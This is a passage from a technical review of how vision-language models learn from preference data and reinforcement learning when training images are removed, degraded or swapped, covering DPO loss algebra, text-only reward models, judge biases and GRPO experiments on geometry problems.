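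The DPO loss depends only on the sum of the two gaps. In the earlier kitchen example, suppose that 1.5 of the 1.8 margin is text gap, because the model has learned to avoid mentioning people in kitchens, and 0.3 is image gap. Suppose also that the image gap changes sign when the photograph is replaced with one of a kitchen with a man at the stove. The margin becomes 1.2, so the implicit reward is still higher for the description without the man, which is now wrong. If the text gap were 0.3 and the image gap 1.5, the margin would go from 1.8 to −1.2, and the implicit reward would be higher for the right description. The loss on the original pair is 0.153 in both cases.

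The text part of the split could be either the reward when the model gets no image or the average reward over many images. The numbers will differ, particularly since a missing image is an unusual input for a VLM, but the algebra holds either way. Zhang and colleagues also put some visual information in the first part, such as the staining style that slides from one hospital share. Roughly the same could happen with photographs, where a model might recognize a kitchen and apply a rule about kitchens without checking who is in it. A blurred image would be enough for that.

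*PEA-DPO* makes a similar split using plain log-probabilities and measures the text part by removing the image. It then infers that if the image part is near zero, the whole gap between the chosen and rejected answers must be too. This doesn't follow from its equation, because the gap would then equal the text part, which may be large. A model can therefore rank its training pairs confidently and correctly while the image contributes nothing, so widening the gap doesn't guarantee better use of the image.

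Some evidence suggests that ordinary DPO enlarges the text part. *Clearer Sight, Fewer Lies* (Zou, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reports that DPO widened the average log-probability gap between accurate and hallucinated answers by 0.44 when the model had the image and by 0.53 when it had only the text. On these figures, the text part accounts for the whole change, although the paper gives no margin of error.

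### Why a text cue can leave little to learn from the image

A text gap matters for more than the final margin, because it also reduces what the model goes on to learn. In the notation used here, the gradient that Rafailov and colleagues derived is

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L} = -\beta\, \mathbb{E}\big[\sigma(-\text{margin})\,\big(\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid m,q) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid m,q)\big)\big].$$

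The factor $\sigma(-\text{margin})$ is the gradient weight that shrinks in the kitchen example. The table gives the loss and the weight for a model that has learned only from text. The log-ratio gap is the margin divided by $\beta$.

| Text-only log-ratio gap | Margin with $\beta = 0.1$ | Loss | Gradient weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.693 | 0.500 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.313 | 0.269 |
| 20 | 2 | 0.127 | 0.119 |
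| 30 | 3 | 0.049 | 0.047 |

At a gap of 30, fitting the text alone has removed 93% of the starting loss. Perfect use of the image could lower the loss by at most another 0.049, and the pair now has less than a tenth of its original weight, so training provides only a small incentive to learn from the image.

A gap of 30 is larger than the shift of about 18.5 that Xie and colleagues measured after ordinary DPO, but long answers can reach it through small changes in each token's probability. If both answers have 100 tokens, the gap reaches 30 when each chosen token becomes about 16% more likely and each rejected token about 14% less likely. A general change of style could do this. A visual fact often depends on one or two words, such as "man", whose probabilities would have to change far more to produce the same gap. The required gap also depends on $\beta$. Zou and colleagues set $\beta$ to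 0.5, so a gap of 6 gives a margin of 3.

The same thing happens in much simpler networks. *Gradient Starvation* (2020) describes a small network that learns to separate two groups of points on a plane. When the points were shifted slightly so that a straight line could separate them, the network learned to use only the horizontal direction, although the vertical one also carried information. Once the network could classify the points correctly from the horizontal direction, the points contributed too little gradient for it to learn anything else. The network used the cross-entropy loss, and DPO's loss is a cross-entropy loss on the margin, so the mechanism should carry over to DPO.

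*DA-DPO* provides indirect evidence from a VLM. It describes a DPO run with LLaVA-1.5-7B on 90% of 180,000 preference pairs, with the rest held out and sorted into four groups by difficulty. The rewards for the harder groups stayed below those for the easier ones throughout training, and this held for three measures of difficulty and three random seeds. However, the measures of difficulty used the image. One was how much better the chosen answer matched the image than the rejected answer did, according to CLIP. The result therefore shows that DPO learns most from easy pairs, but not that the easy pairs are the ones a model can judge from the text.

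The saturation argument also assumes that the model learns the text cue first. It may not, because a VLM can already use images before DPO begins. If it has a good internal signal for whether there is a man in the picture, amplifying that signal may be as easy as learning a new stylistic habit.

### When a text-only fit is not enough

Saturation can happen only on pairs where the text points to the right answer. Take a dataset in which text settles half of the pairs and only the image can settle the other half. In this second half, the same question and answers appear with opposite labels equally often, depending on the picture. A model that ignores the image must assign some fixed margin $\mu$ to one label and $-\mu$ to the other. Its average loss on two such pairs is

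$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big[\log(1+e^{-\mu}) + \log(1+e^{\mu})\big] = \log\big(2\cosh(\mu/2)\big) \ge \ln 2.$$

A model that ignores the images does best on this half by setting $\mu$ to 0, which gives a loss of ln 2, or about 0.693. Even with zero loss on the other half, its average loss can't fall below half of ln 2, or about 0.35. Only a model that uses the images can go lower. DPO can therefore learn from images in principle, but how much it learns from them depends on the data.

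Real text cues are usually right most of the time, but not always. If they favour the correct answer in a fraction $p$ of pairs, the lowest loss from text alone is $-p\ln p - (1-p)\ln(1-p)$. With $p = 0.9$ this is 0.325, close to the floor in the half-and-half example. The best text-only margin is then 2.2 in favour of the answer that the cue suggests. At that margin, pairs where the cue is right have a gradient weight of only 0.1, while pairs where it is wrong have a weight of 0.9, nearly twice their starting weight. Changing how the model uses the cue can't lower the loss any further, so any further reduction has to come from whatever else predicts the label, including the image. A strong text cue that sometimes fails therefore leaves much more loss for the image to reduce than a cue that never fails.

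Memorization weakens this conclusion. In most preference datasets, each pair of answers appears with only one image, so a large enough model could push the training loss below the floor by memorizing which answer won in each pair, without using the images. This would not help on new pairs, where the floor still holds.

Memorizing the text doesn't work if the training set contains the same question and answers with opposite labels. Zhang and colleagues build such pairs from pathology reports. For example, to ask whether a breast tumour contains necrosis, or dead tissue, they take two slides from different patients, one whose report records necrosis as present and one whose report records it as absent. If ordinary DPO trained on both, the text gap would raise the margin on one slide and lower it by the same amount on the other, so the sum of the two margins would contain only image gaps.

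Natural photographs can work in the same way. In *Symmetrical Visual Contrastive Optimization*, Wu, Sun and colleagues (2025) assembled more than 11,000 pairs of similar images that differ in some detail, such as a dog in one and a cat in the other. The two images in a pair share a question, and the right answer for one is wrong for the other.

Wu and colleagues built this dataset because they think the chosen and rejected answers in ordinary preference pairs often differ in wording and style rather than in anything visible. They argue that DPO on such pairs trains the VLM as if it were a text-only language model. This is plausible for Silkie's data, but less convincing for RLHF-V's closely matched pairs. Wu and colleagues illustrate the point but don't count how many pairs differ mainly in style.

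Wu and colleagues also measured a VLM's perplexity on captions for 1,000 pairs of contrasting images before preference training. Perplexity is lower when a model assigns a text more probability. Oddly, average perplexity was lowest with no image, higher with the contrasting image, and highest with the matching one. A caption about a dog, for example, would tend to be less probable with a picture of a dog than with a picture of a cat. They interpret this as neglect of the image, but the cause may be simpler. A model tuned for conversation may give more probability to long, chatty answers when it receives an image, which would make any short caption less likely. DPO also depends on how the probabilities of two answers compare, and a model can give both captions low probability and still rank them correctly.

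### How training without images changes answers about images

The loss lets a model learn from the text of its training pairs. What it learns can improve its answers when images are restored, because a VLM uses the same language model with or without them. Visual tokens and word tokens pass through the same layers, and the same output layer chooses the next word. If training without images makes the model less likely to add people to a scene, or more likely to stop after describing the main objects, it will keep these tendencies when it receives a picture.

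A habit like this can remove many hallucinations because the model could already tell the images apart to some extent. Suppose that before training it mentions a man in 30% of descriptions of empty kitchens and in 90% of descriptions of kitchens with a man in them. If training lowers the log-odds of mentioning a man by 1 for every image, the false mentions fall to 14% and the true ones to 77%. The hallucination rate more than halves, although the model has learned nothing new about what a man looks like, and it now leaves out more of the men who are there.

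In *Say Less, Hallucinate Less?*, Lee (2026) tested how far such a shift can go. Lee compared LLaVA-1.5-7B with four public versions of it that other teams had preference-trained with images. Lee then added a constant, the same for every picture, to the original model's score for the token that ends an answer, so that the model stopped earlier and mentioned the same share of the objects in the images as each trained version. The table shows the results on 500 COCO photographs, and the last column also gives the result on a second set of 500.

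| Model | CHAIR$_i$ (%) | Share of real objects mentioned (%) | Words per description | Share of the CHAIR$_i$ gain reproduced by stopping earlier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 14.4 | 80.5 | 90 | – |
| RLAIF-V | 3.4 | 68.4 | 93 | 61%, then 58% |
| CHAIR-DPO | 3.9 | 65.1 | 78 | 77%, then 61% |
| CSR | 5.5 | 66.0 | 75 | 86%, then 74% |
| HA-DPO | 12.1 | 76.2 | 84 | Too imprecise to say |

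For three of the four models, a change that does not depend on the image reproduced more than half of the improvement. On the first set, no model had a statistically significant gain in F1, and on the second set, CSR did significantly worse than the original model. This is good evidence that models trained with DPO-style methods can score well on CHAIR largely by naming fewer objects.

All four models had images during training, so Lee's results don't show that training without images would have had the same effect. Part of the models' gain also remained after Lee matched the share of objects mentioned. RLAIF-V, for example, kept an advantage of 4.3 to 5.0 percentage points in CHAIR$_i$. The remaining gain could come from better use of the image or from learning which objects are risky to mention in general. On AMBER, where RLAIF-V's coverage had barely dropped, stopping earlier reproduced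 only 20% of its gain.

The trained models also don't simply write less. RLAIF-V's descriptions are slightly longer than the original model's. When Lee matched the models by number of words instead of by objects mentioned, stopping earlier reproduced at most 24% of the gain. When Lee made RLAIF-V, CHAIR-DPO and CSR write more, they recovered only 2% to 9% of the lost coverage, because 94% to 96% of the added mentions repeated kinds of objects already in the description. These models seem to have become more selective about what they name.

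DPO also changed answer length very little in other measurements. In *Hallucination Mitigation for Large Vision-Language Models via Implicit Feature Stabilization* (2026), DPO shortened LLaVA-1.6's average answer from 131 to 127 tokens on AMBER, from 44 to 42 on MMHal-Bench and from 164 to 160 on Object HalBench. *CHiP* reports comparable lengths before and after both DPO and its own modified method. In a manual check, the modified method's answers tended to leave out ambiguous or uncertain objects.

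*Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026) describes earlier research on text-only chatbots in which a reward based only on length reproduced most of the benefit of reinforcement learning from human feedback. The trained models scored better by writing longer answers. In VLMs, however, length is unlikely to explain lower hallucination scores, and caution about naming objects is a much more plausible explanation.

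### Four explanations and their predictions

At least four explanations could account for a model scoring about as well after training with altered images as after normal training.

- **Predictable labels.** The text of the training pairs reveals which answer won, so the model has little need for the image.
- **Better answering style.** Training makes the model more cautious or better at following the format of the test, and this raises its score regardless of the image.
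- **Insensitive benchmarks.** Normal training does improve the model's use of images, but the test doesn't detect it.
- **Sampling noise.** The test is too small to reveal a difference between the two kinds of training, or the original gain was never real.

Their predictions partly differ. In the last column, a test is image-dependent if a model needs the image to answer and can't raise its score by being cautious.

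| Explanation | Deleted images | Degraded images | Swapped images | Image-dependent test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictable labels | Gain survives, but shrinks on data without text cues | Gain survives even severe damage | Gain mostly survives | Normal training has little or no advantage |
| Better answering style | Gain survives on tests that reward the style | Same | Same, if the preferred style stays the same | Little gain from either kind of training, except through format |
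| Insensitive benchmarks | Scores match on the insensitive test | Same | Same, unless the contradictions do damage | Normal training wins, by more as the damage to the images increases |
| Sampling noise | Retained gain varies widely between runs | Same | Same | A larger test or more runs may reveal a difference |

The first two explanations are easy to confuse, but either can be true without the other, and both can be true at once. Predictable labels explain why the model doesn't need the image during training, but not why its score rises. A better answering style explains the rise. A model might, for instance, learn to recognize the winning answers by a quirk of wording that doesn't improve its test score. In the Silkie experiments, always preferring the longest answer made the MMHal-Bench score worse.

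The existing results are consistent with more than one explanation. On ViLP, where questions require the image and caution earns no credit, Luo and colleagues found almost no difference between training with clean images and training with corrupted ones. This fits poorly with the idea that normal training brings a large visual benefit that other benchmarks miss. It is consistent with the other three explanations, because normal DPO barely improved ViLP scores.

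Zou and colleagues' results on reading text in images also fit poorly with the idea that DPO has a hidden visual benefit. After ordinary DPO, accuracy fell from 43.5% to 29.0% on KIE-HVQA and barely changed on TextHalu-Bench, from 64.9% to 65.2%. Zou and colleagues attribute part of the fall to KIE-HVQA's long and complicated instructions, so it may not reflect worse vision.

Comparing deletion with swapping could reveal more than either test alone. If a model learns only from the text, swapping the images shouldn't matter much, because the wrong images can teach it something false only if it learns from them. A gain that survived deletion but shrank after swapping would therefore suggest that DPO uses the images when they are present, even though it can produce the gain without them.

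## Reward models trained on text alone and measurements of text-driven preference

If the text of a preference pair reveals which answer was preferred, a model should be able to predict the preference without the image. Li, Wen and colleagues (2025) tested this with reward models in *The Devil Is in the Details*. When they removed the images from both training and testing, the models still picked the preferred answer about 90% of the time, compared with 91% with images. On pairs from a different dataset, however, even the models that had images were right only 68% of the time.

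### What a reward model shares with DPO

A reward model takes an image, a question and an answer, and returns a single number for how good the answer is. Developers use it to pick the best of several answers, or as the signal in reinforcement learning. Its usual training loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(r(m,q,y_w) - r(m,q,y_l)\big)\big].$$

Replacing $r$ with the implicit reward turns this loss into the DPO loss, so a text cue that separates preferred from rejected responses can lower either loss.

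A reward model has its own output layer and can respond to any feature of the finished answer, whereas DPO can change the implicit reward only by changing token probabilities, which also changes what the model writes. The accuracy of a text-only reward model therefore indicates how well the text alone predicts the preference labels, but not how much of that relationship DPO would learn or how learning it would change the model's answers.

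### Accuracy with the images removed

Li, Wen and colleagues started from InternVL2-8B, an open VLM, and replaced the layer that predicts the next word with one that outputs a score. They froze the image encoder and trained the rest for one pass over the data. They trained each model on one of three datasets: VLFeedback, with 79,258 training instructions; POVID, with 16,336; or a version of RLHF-V with 5,265. POVID's rejected answers are correct answers with hallucinations inserted. The test sets had 1,000, 400 and 400 instructions, and shared no images with the training sets.

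The table gives the percentage of test pairs in which the model scored the preferred answer higher. Guessing would give 50%.

| Images in training | Images in testing | VLFeedback | POVID | RLHF-V | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 87.1 | 100.0 | 87.0 | 91.4 |
| No | No | 85.4 | 99.5 | 85.5 | 90.1 |
| No | Yes | 86.2 | 99.8 | 84.0 | 90.0 |
| Yes | No | 82.5 | 98.8 | 84.3 | 88.5 |

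The third row is closest to no-image DPO, because the model trains without images and is then tested with them. It keeps 97% of the above-chance accuracy. The change in input format between training and testing evidently did little harm, though it was one of the worries about deleting images instead of blanking them.

The small differences between rows are uncertain. On RLHF-V, the first two rows differ by six pairs out of 400, which is within sampling error. But the text-only models' accuracy is far too high to be due to chance.

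Text alone predicted the preferred answer about as well on RLHF-V as on VLFeedback. This is the most surprising result, because the paired answers in RLHF-V are so closely matched that a model might have been expected to need the image to tell them apart.

Length explains only part of this. The chosen answer is longer in 67.8% of RLHF-V pairs, 59.8% of VLFeedback pairs and 31.5% of POVID pairs. When Li, Wen and colleagues balanced the test sets for length, the accuracy of the text-only models fell only slightly. In POVID, they noticed that the inserted hallucinations often add unrequested descriptive details, so a model can learn to penalize such details whether or not they are true. They do not identify the cue in RLHF-V, but corrected passages may read differently from the model's original text.

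### Why the models fail on other datasets

Li, Wen and colleagues then tested each model on the other two datasets. These are the results for models that had images throughout.

| Trained on | Tested on VLFeedback | Tested on POVID | Tested on RLHF-V |
|---|---|---|---|
| VLFeedback | 87.1 | 89.5 | 69.0 |
| POVID | 60.0 | 100.0 | 47.8 |
| RLHF-V | 67.5 | 75.0 | 87.0 |

Accuracy averaged 68.1% across the six cases where a model was trained on one dataset and tested on another. The model trained on POVID got every POVID pair right but did no better than guessing on RLHF-V. One reason may be answer length, since shorter answers usually win in POVID and longer ones in RLHF-V. The amount of training data mattered little. A model trained on 3,000 VLFeedback instructions averaged 78.8% on the other two datasets, compared with 79.3% for one trained on all 79,258.

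Li, Wen and colleagues attribute much of the failure to *unimodal spurious correlations*, patterns in the text that predict the label in one dataset but not in others. To test this, they split each unfamiliar test set into pairs that the text-only model trained on the same data got right and pairs it got wrong. The model with images was on average 39.5 percentage points less accurate on the pairs the text-only model got wrong, and the gap ranged from 14.2 to 57.5 points across the six transfers.

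This is good evidence that the two models make similar mistakes, but it probably overstates the reliance on text. Some pairs are hard for any model, because the difference between the answers is subtle or the label is wrong. Both models would tend to fail on those pairs even if one of them used the image well.

### What this implies for DPO without images

The 10,000 Silkie pairs in the Bunny experiment come from VLFeedback. If text alone predicts about 85% of VLFeedback's labels, deleting the images removed little of what DPO needed to fit its training pairs.

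MMHal-Bench is not a sample of VLFeedback, so a text cue that predicts the labels in VLFeedback may not lead to better answers on MMHal-Bench. Gains from text cues should therefore vary across benchmarks, and a match between normal and no-image training on one benchmark is weak evidence of a match on others.

Other teams obtained much larger gains by training LLaVA on the RLHF-V dataset. The main reason to expect those gains to depend on images was that the dataset's paired answers are closely matched. But text can predict its preference labels too, so some of the gain now seems more likely to remain without the images.

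### Giving more weight to pairs that text cannot settle

To correct the problem, Li, Wen and colleagues train two reward models side by side, one with images and one without. Each pair's loss in the main model is multiplied by

$$w = \frac{\mathcal{L}_{\text{text}}}{\mathcal{L}_{\text{image}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{text}}},$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{text}}$ is the text-only model's loss on that pair and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{image}}$ is the main model's. Suppose the main model's loss on two pairs is 0.3. If the text-only model finds one pair easy, with a loss of 0.1, the weight is 0.25. If it gets the other wrong, with a loss of 1.2, the weight is 0.8. The second pair therefore counts about three times as much. After training, they discard the text-only model.

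Average accuracy on unfamiliar datasets rose from 68.1% to 78.5%, while accuracy on familiar ones fell from 91.4% to 90.2%. Versions with 2 billion and 4 billion parameters gained 6.4 and 6.8 points on unfamiliar data. The training data must therefore have contained useful information that the standard method did not use. Some of it was probably visual, but the weights are also higher for difficult pairs in general, and *DA-DPO* found that emphasizing difficult pairs can help by itself.

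The reward models also chose the best of 64 answers from InternVL2-8B. The MMHal grader, GPT-4o, received the images in this version of the test.

| Reward model's training data | Method | MMHal score | LLaVA-Bench | MM-Vet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (a single answer) | – | 3.26 | 73.3 | 43.4 |
| VLFeedback | Standard | 3.70 | 80.5 | 49.0 |
| VLFeedback | Reweighted | 3.74 | 84.7 | 50.2 |
| POVID | Standard | 3.43 | 69.6 | 46.7 |
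| POVID | Reweighted | 3.71 | 73.8 | 47.3 |
| RLHF-V | Standard | 3.55 | 73.1 | 39.9 |
| RLHF-V | Reweighted | 3.61 | 79.6 | 44.5 |

The standard RLHF-V model raised the MMHal score but lowered the MM-Vet score, an uneven result one would expect from a model that relies on dataset-specific cues. The reweighted models did better in every comparison, but the MMHal differences of 0.04 and 0.06 are too small to be meaningful on 96 questions. The comparison does not include text-only reward models, so it does not show whether they can also improve a VLM's answers.

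### How much of DPO's preference remains without the image

Xie and colleagues used a measurement closer to DPO itself. For pairs of accurate and hallucinated answers, they calculated how much higher the accurate answer's log-probability was under LLaVA-1.5-7B. They did this with the image and with zeros in place of the visual input, before and after preference training.

Before training, the gaps between the two answers had nearly the same distribution with and without the image. Xie and colleagues conclude that text dominated the untrained model's preferences. The next table shows how far training shifted the gap in favour of the accurate answer. V-DPO, their modified loss, adds a reward for making the answer depend on the image.

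| Training | Shift with the image | Shift without it | Shift in the difference between the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 18.54 | 7.58 | 11.25 |
| V-DPO | 19.17 | 6.35 | 11.10 |

After ordinary DPO, the shift without the image was 41% of the shift with it. V-DPO reduced this share to 33%. However, the last column, which directly measures the image's contribution, was slightly lower for V-DPO. That column does not equal the difference between the other two, perhaps because the shifts are not simple averages. The evidence that V-DPO made these preferences depend more on the image is therefore mixed. It is clearer on pairs that keep the answer fixed and change the image, where the text part cancels. On those pairs, the shift was 11.01 for V-DPO and 9.37 for ordinary DPO.

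The 41% figure contrasts with Zou, Deng and colleagues' experiment, in which DPO widened the gap at least as much without the image as with it. The models and data differ, so the share of DPO's effect that comes from text may vary widely between set-ups.

### A label that text can predict need not have been learned from text

When the text and the image both indicate the right answer, a reward model could use either one. Suppose it learns to check the image when a description mentions a man in the kitchen, and also learns that descriptions that mention people are usually rejected. It will still do well without the image. Its accuracy in that test shows that it can do well from the text alone, but not that it ignores the image when it has one.

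The probability measurements have a similar weakness. Suppose DPO taught a model to mention a man only when it detects one. With zeros as the visual input, the model detects no man, so it would also lower the probability of the false description. The measurement would then count a visual skill as a text-only preference. It can also miss a real text-only preference, because zeros are an unusual input and might disrupt a habit the model learned from text.

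Training without images avoids both problems, since whatever the model learns must come from the text. But the result applies only to that model, because one trained on the same pairs with images may learn something else.

### Preferences that carry over from text to images

Text can also help a model learn to judge answers to questions about images. In *RoVRM*, Wang, Gan and colleagues (2024) trained a reward model based on LLaVA-1.5-7B in three stages. They trained it first on UltraFeedback, a large set of comparisons between text-only chatbot answers, then on multimodal pairs with captions in place of the images, and finally on pairs with the images themselves.

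A reward model trained first on UltraFeedback, with only 5,000 image pairs in the last stage, performed about as well as one trained on 83,000 image pairs alone. A reward model that had seen no image pairs could also guide a VLM, but the results were worse, especially in reinforcement learning. UltraFeedback is unrelated to the images in the later stages, so its benefit can't come from quirks in the wording of the multimodal pairs. Some of what makes an answer good must be common to text-only and multimodal settings.

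The same approach improved DPO. On AMBER, ordinary DPO lowered LLaVA-1.5-7B's hallucination rate from 37.1% to 22.2%, and DPO with the added text and caption stages lowered it to 17.6%. Coverage was 50.3% before training, 49.6% after ordinary DPO and 50.7% after the version with added stages, so the extra improvement did not come from naming fewer of the objects in the image. Because captions describe the image in words and the last stage used real images, the result shows that text preferences can supplement image-based training, but not that they can replace it.

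In *MSRL*, Wang, Huo and colleagues (2026) applied a similar training method to InternVL3.5-8B. They used reinforcement learning on 400,000 text preferences, followed by 20,000 examples with captions and 20,000 with images or videos. The table shows accuracy on VL-RewardBench, a test of how well models choose between two answers about an image.

| Training | General | Hallucination | Reasoning | Average |
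|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multimodal pairs only | 57.2 | 74.5 | 68.2 | 66.6 |
| All stages | 75.4 | 78.2 | 74.2 | 75.9 |
| Without the text stage | 62.7 | 73.4 | 70.2 | 68.8 |
| Without the final image stage | 70.8 | 74.6 | 72.4 | 72.6 |

Without the final stage, the model still beat the one trained only on multimodal pairs by six points on average, but the two were nearly equal at spotting hallucinations, at 74.6% and 74.5%. Adding the final stage raised the hallucination score to 78.2%. Training on text preferences seems to have improved general answer quality more than the model's ability to check claims against a picture. Even the version without the final stage had some fine-tuning with visual input, during the caption stage.

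*BaseReward* (2025) also found text data useful. Of the seven datasets that gave its Qwen2.5-VL-7B reward model significant gains, four contained only text. The transfer seems to run mainly from text to multimodal tasks, since adding the multimodal datasets did not improve the model's accuracy on text-only tests.

### Tests of newer reward models and judges in 2026

Li, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling*, showed that the choice of training pairs determines which cues a reward model learns. They kept Qwen3-VL frozen and trained a small scoring layer on its internal activations. When the rejected caption came from another image, the scorer reached 99% accuracy in training but did worse on a benchmark than the untrained model, because it had learned length and style cues. When they trained it to prefer human captions to a model's captions of the same images,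 benchmark accuracy fell to 36%, well below chance. Using pairs of captions that differed in one fact, such as the colour of a fence, removed most of these cues and gave much better results.

They also ran DPO on a VLM's own answers. The share of descriptions with a hallucinated object fell from 44.6% to 41.4% when an automatic checker chose the winners, to 41.2% when the pairs were random, and to 39.0% when their reward model chose the pairs. All of these runs used images, but they suggest that part of DPO's benefit may not depend on accurate labels. If so, a gain that survives without images doesn't necessarily mean the model found the right labels in the text.

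*When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (Zou, Sridhar and colleagues, 2026) tested six judges, mostly older models, with and without the image. These judges are general-purpose VLMs prompted to compare answers. Adding the image changed accuracy by between −1.0 and +2.9 percentage points on the MLLM-as-a-Judge benchmark and raised it by 1.9 to 4.0 points on VL-RewardBench. GPT-4o scored 61.1% on VL-RewardBench with the image and 57.9% without it, so the image provided more than a quarter of its small advantage over guessing. On MLLM-as-a-Judge, the corresponding share was only 6%.

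The judges tended to prefer whichever answer gave more explanation and detail. On MLLM-as-a-Judge, GPT-4o's accuracy was 59.0 points lower when the more informative answer was the wrong choice. The difference was still 44.6 points after Zou, Sridhar and colleagues equalized the answers' lengths. A similar bias in GPT-4V, which graded VLFeedback's answers, could help explain why text predicts the dataset's labels so well. A text-only reward model might be reproducing GPT-4V's bias toward detailed answers.

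Judges get some benefit from images. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026) reports that judges given blank images became worse at separating correct from incorrect answers in 40 of 44 combinations of judge and condition.

*A Low Grounding Score Is Not an Ungrounded Judge* (Khanbayov and Kurban, 2026) provides the strongest evidence that judges use the image. Khanbayov and Kurban wrote pairs of explanations that differed in one visual claim, true in one and false in the other, and matched the wording so that the text alone should not reveal which was true. A judge that ignored the image would score the true version higher at most half the time. VisualPRM-8B, a reward model trained to grade reasoning steps, scored the true version higher 85% of the time, averaged over four datasets. Gemini 3.5 Flash, the newest of the nine judges, did so 87% of the time.

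Khanbayov and Kurban also edited the images to make the false claim true and checked whether the verdict changed. Scores were lower on this test, partly because judges sometimes missed the edit. On one set of 22 questions, Llama-3.2-Vision always preferred the true explanation with the original image but scored zero for responding to the edits. A reward model whose verdict stays the same when the image changes may therefore still be using the image.

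## Reinforcement learning and fine-tuning without the right image

The fullest test of blank and swapped training images uses reinforcement learning rather than DPO. In *Understanding the Role of Hallucination in Reinforcement Post-Training of Multimodal Reasoning Models*, Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026) trained two sizes of Qwen2.5-VL on geometry problems, with either the right diagrams or blank or unrelated ones. Without the right diagrams, the smaller model kept about half of its gain and the larger one kept most or all of it. Training with the right diagrams improved both models by more than sampling error can easily explain, unlike normal training in the DPO experiments that deleted or degraded images.

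### How GRPO works

The training method was group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which developers often use to improve reasoning. The model writes a group of answers to each question, here five, with its reasoning included. A simple program then gives each answer a reward $R_i$ for reaching the correct result in the required format. GRPO turns the rewards into *advantages* by comparing them within the group:

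$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}{\text{standard deviation}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}.$$

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. A cap on the size of each update and a KL penalty, like the one in the objective DPO is derived from, keep the model from changing too fast.

Suppose a right answer gets a reward of 1 and a wrong one 0. If one of five answers is right, the mean is 0.2 and the standard deviation 0.4, so the right answer gets an advantage of 2 and each wrong one −0.5. If all five are wrong, every advantage is 0 and the model learns nothing from the question. The reward doesn't depend on how the model got its answer, so guessing a missing angle correctly gets the same reward as reading it off the diagram.

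### Blank images, random images and missing text

Zhang, Peng and colleagues used the 2,100 training problems of Geometry3K, which pair a diagram with a short text. They altered the problems in three ways, and trained a separate model on each version:

- They replaced every diagram with a blank image.
- They replaced every diagram with a random one from the same dataset.
- They kept the diagram but removed the conditions and the question from the text, sometimes leaving only a general instruction to answer step by step.

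The third version leaves some problems solvable because many diagrams show the given values and mark the unknown one. In every run, the reward still depended on the correct answer to the original problem.

The table shows average accuracy on four tests of visual mathematics (MathVision, MathVerse, MathVista and We-Math), all with their images intact.

| Training | 3B average (%) | 3B retained gain | 7B average (%) | 7B retained gain |
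|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.72 | – | 50.89 | – |
| Normal | 44.74 | 1 | 53.52 | 1 |
| Blank images | 42.25 | 0.50 | 53.15 | 0.86 |
| Random images | 42.45 | 0.54 | 54.23 | 1.27 |
| Text removed | 42.34 | 0.52 | 53.51 | 1.00 |

The tests have between 1,000 and about 4,000 questions each, so the standard error of the difference between two models' average scores is roughly 0.6 points, assuming their results on the same question have a correlation of 0.5. The 3B model's 2.49-point drop from blank images is therefore probably real, but the 7B model's apparent 0.71-point gain from random images could easily be chance.

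The averages also combine very different results from individual tests. With random images, the 3B model kept 94% of its gain on MathVista but only 12% on We-Math.

Zhang, Peng and colleagues repeated the blank-image experiment with two other training sets. MMR1-V0 has 7,000 varied visual mathematics problems, and CLEVR has questions about computer-drawn scenes of simple objects.

| Training set | Model | Untrained (%) | Normal (%) | Blank images (%) | Retained gain |
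|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMR1-V0 | 3B | 39.72 | 48.23 | 46.78 | 0.83 |
| MMR1-V0 | 7B | 50.89 | 55.31 | 54.79 | 0.88 |
| CLEVR | 3B | 39.72 | 43.24 | 42.24 | 0.72 |
| CLEVR | 7B | 50.89 | 51.93 | 52.37 | 1.42 |

The MMR1-V0 results are the most informative because normal training helped most there. The last figure for CLEVR means little because normal training gained only about one point. The CLEVR runs also used the same four mathematics tests, so they don't show whether a model can learn to count or compare objects from blank images.

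### An odd result on MathVerse

The 7B model trained on blank Geometry3K images has a higher overall MathVerse score than the normally trained model, 48.86% against 47.56%, but the scores for individual problem versions weaken that result. MathVerse presents each problem in five versions that move more and more of the information into the picture, and in the fifth even the question appears only there. Zhang, Peng and colleagues give separate scores for the first four versions, and the blank-image model does worse on all of them.

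The lead from training on blank images must therefore come from the fifth version. The five versions are equally large, so subtraction gives the missing scores for the fifth: about 31% for the untrained model, 33% after normal training and 44% after training on blank images. It is strange that blank images help most where the question is in the image. Perhaps the training changed how the model responds to a prompt with no written question, which would have little to do with geometry.

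On the four MathVerse versions with a written question, blank-image training kept only about half of the gain. Without the fifth version, the share of the gain that the model keeps across all four tests falls from 0.86 to 0.63, which is still large but closer to the 3B result.

### Blanking the images at test time

A model trained on blank images might have learned to ignore pictures altogether. To check, Zhang, Peng and colleagues also blanked the test images.

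| Model | Training | Normal test images (%) | Blank test images (%) | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B | None | 39.72 | 23.82 | 15.90 |
| 3B | Normal | 44.74 | 26.12 | 18.62 |
| 3B | Blank images | 42.25 | 25.45 | 16.80 |
| 7B | None | 50.89 | 29.20 | 21.69 |
| 7B | Normal | 53.52 | 30.68 | 22.84 |
| 7B | Blank images | 53.15 | 31.54 | 21.61 |

The 7B model trained on blank images fell from 53.15% to 31.54% when the test images were removed, so it was still using them. But training did not seem to make it use them any better, since its advantage over the untrained model was 2.26 points with the test images and 2.34 points without them. Normal training made both models slightly more dependent on the images, by 1.15 points for the 7B model and 2.72 points for the 3B model. The right diagrams may therefore have taught them something extra, though the 7B difference is small enough to be noise.

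### Why spoiled problems can still teach

Zhang, Peng and colleagues suggest that training without the right image mostly strengthens reasoning that the language model can already do. Most answers to a problem without the right image are wrong, so GRPO ignores or discourages them. It reinforces the few that are correct, some of which use sound reasoning. The researchers add that reinforcement learning changes a model less than supervised fine-tuning does, which limits the damage from bad examples.

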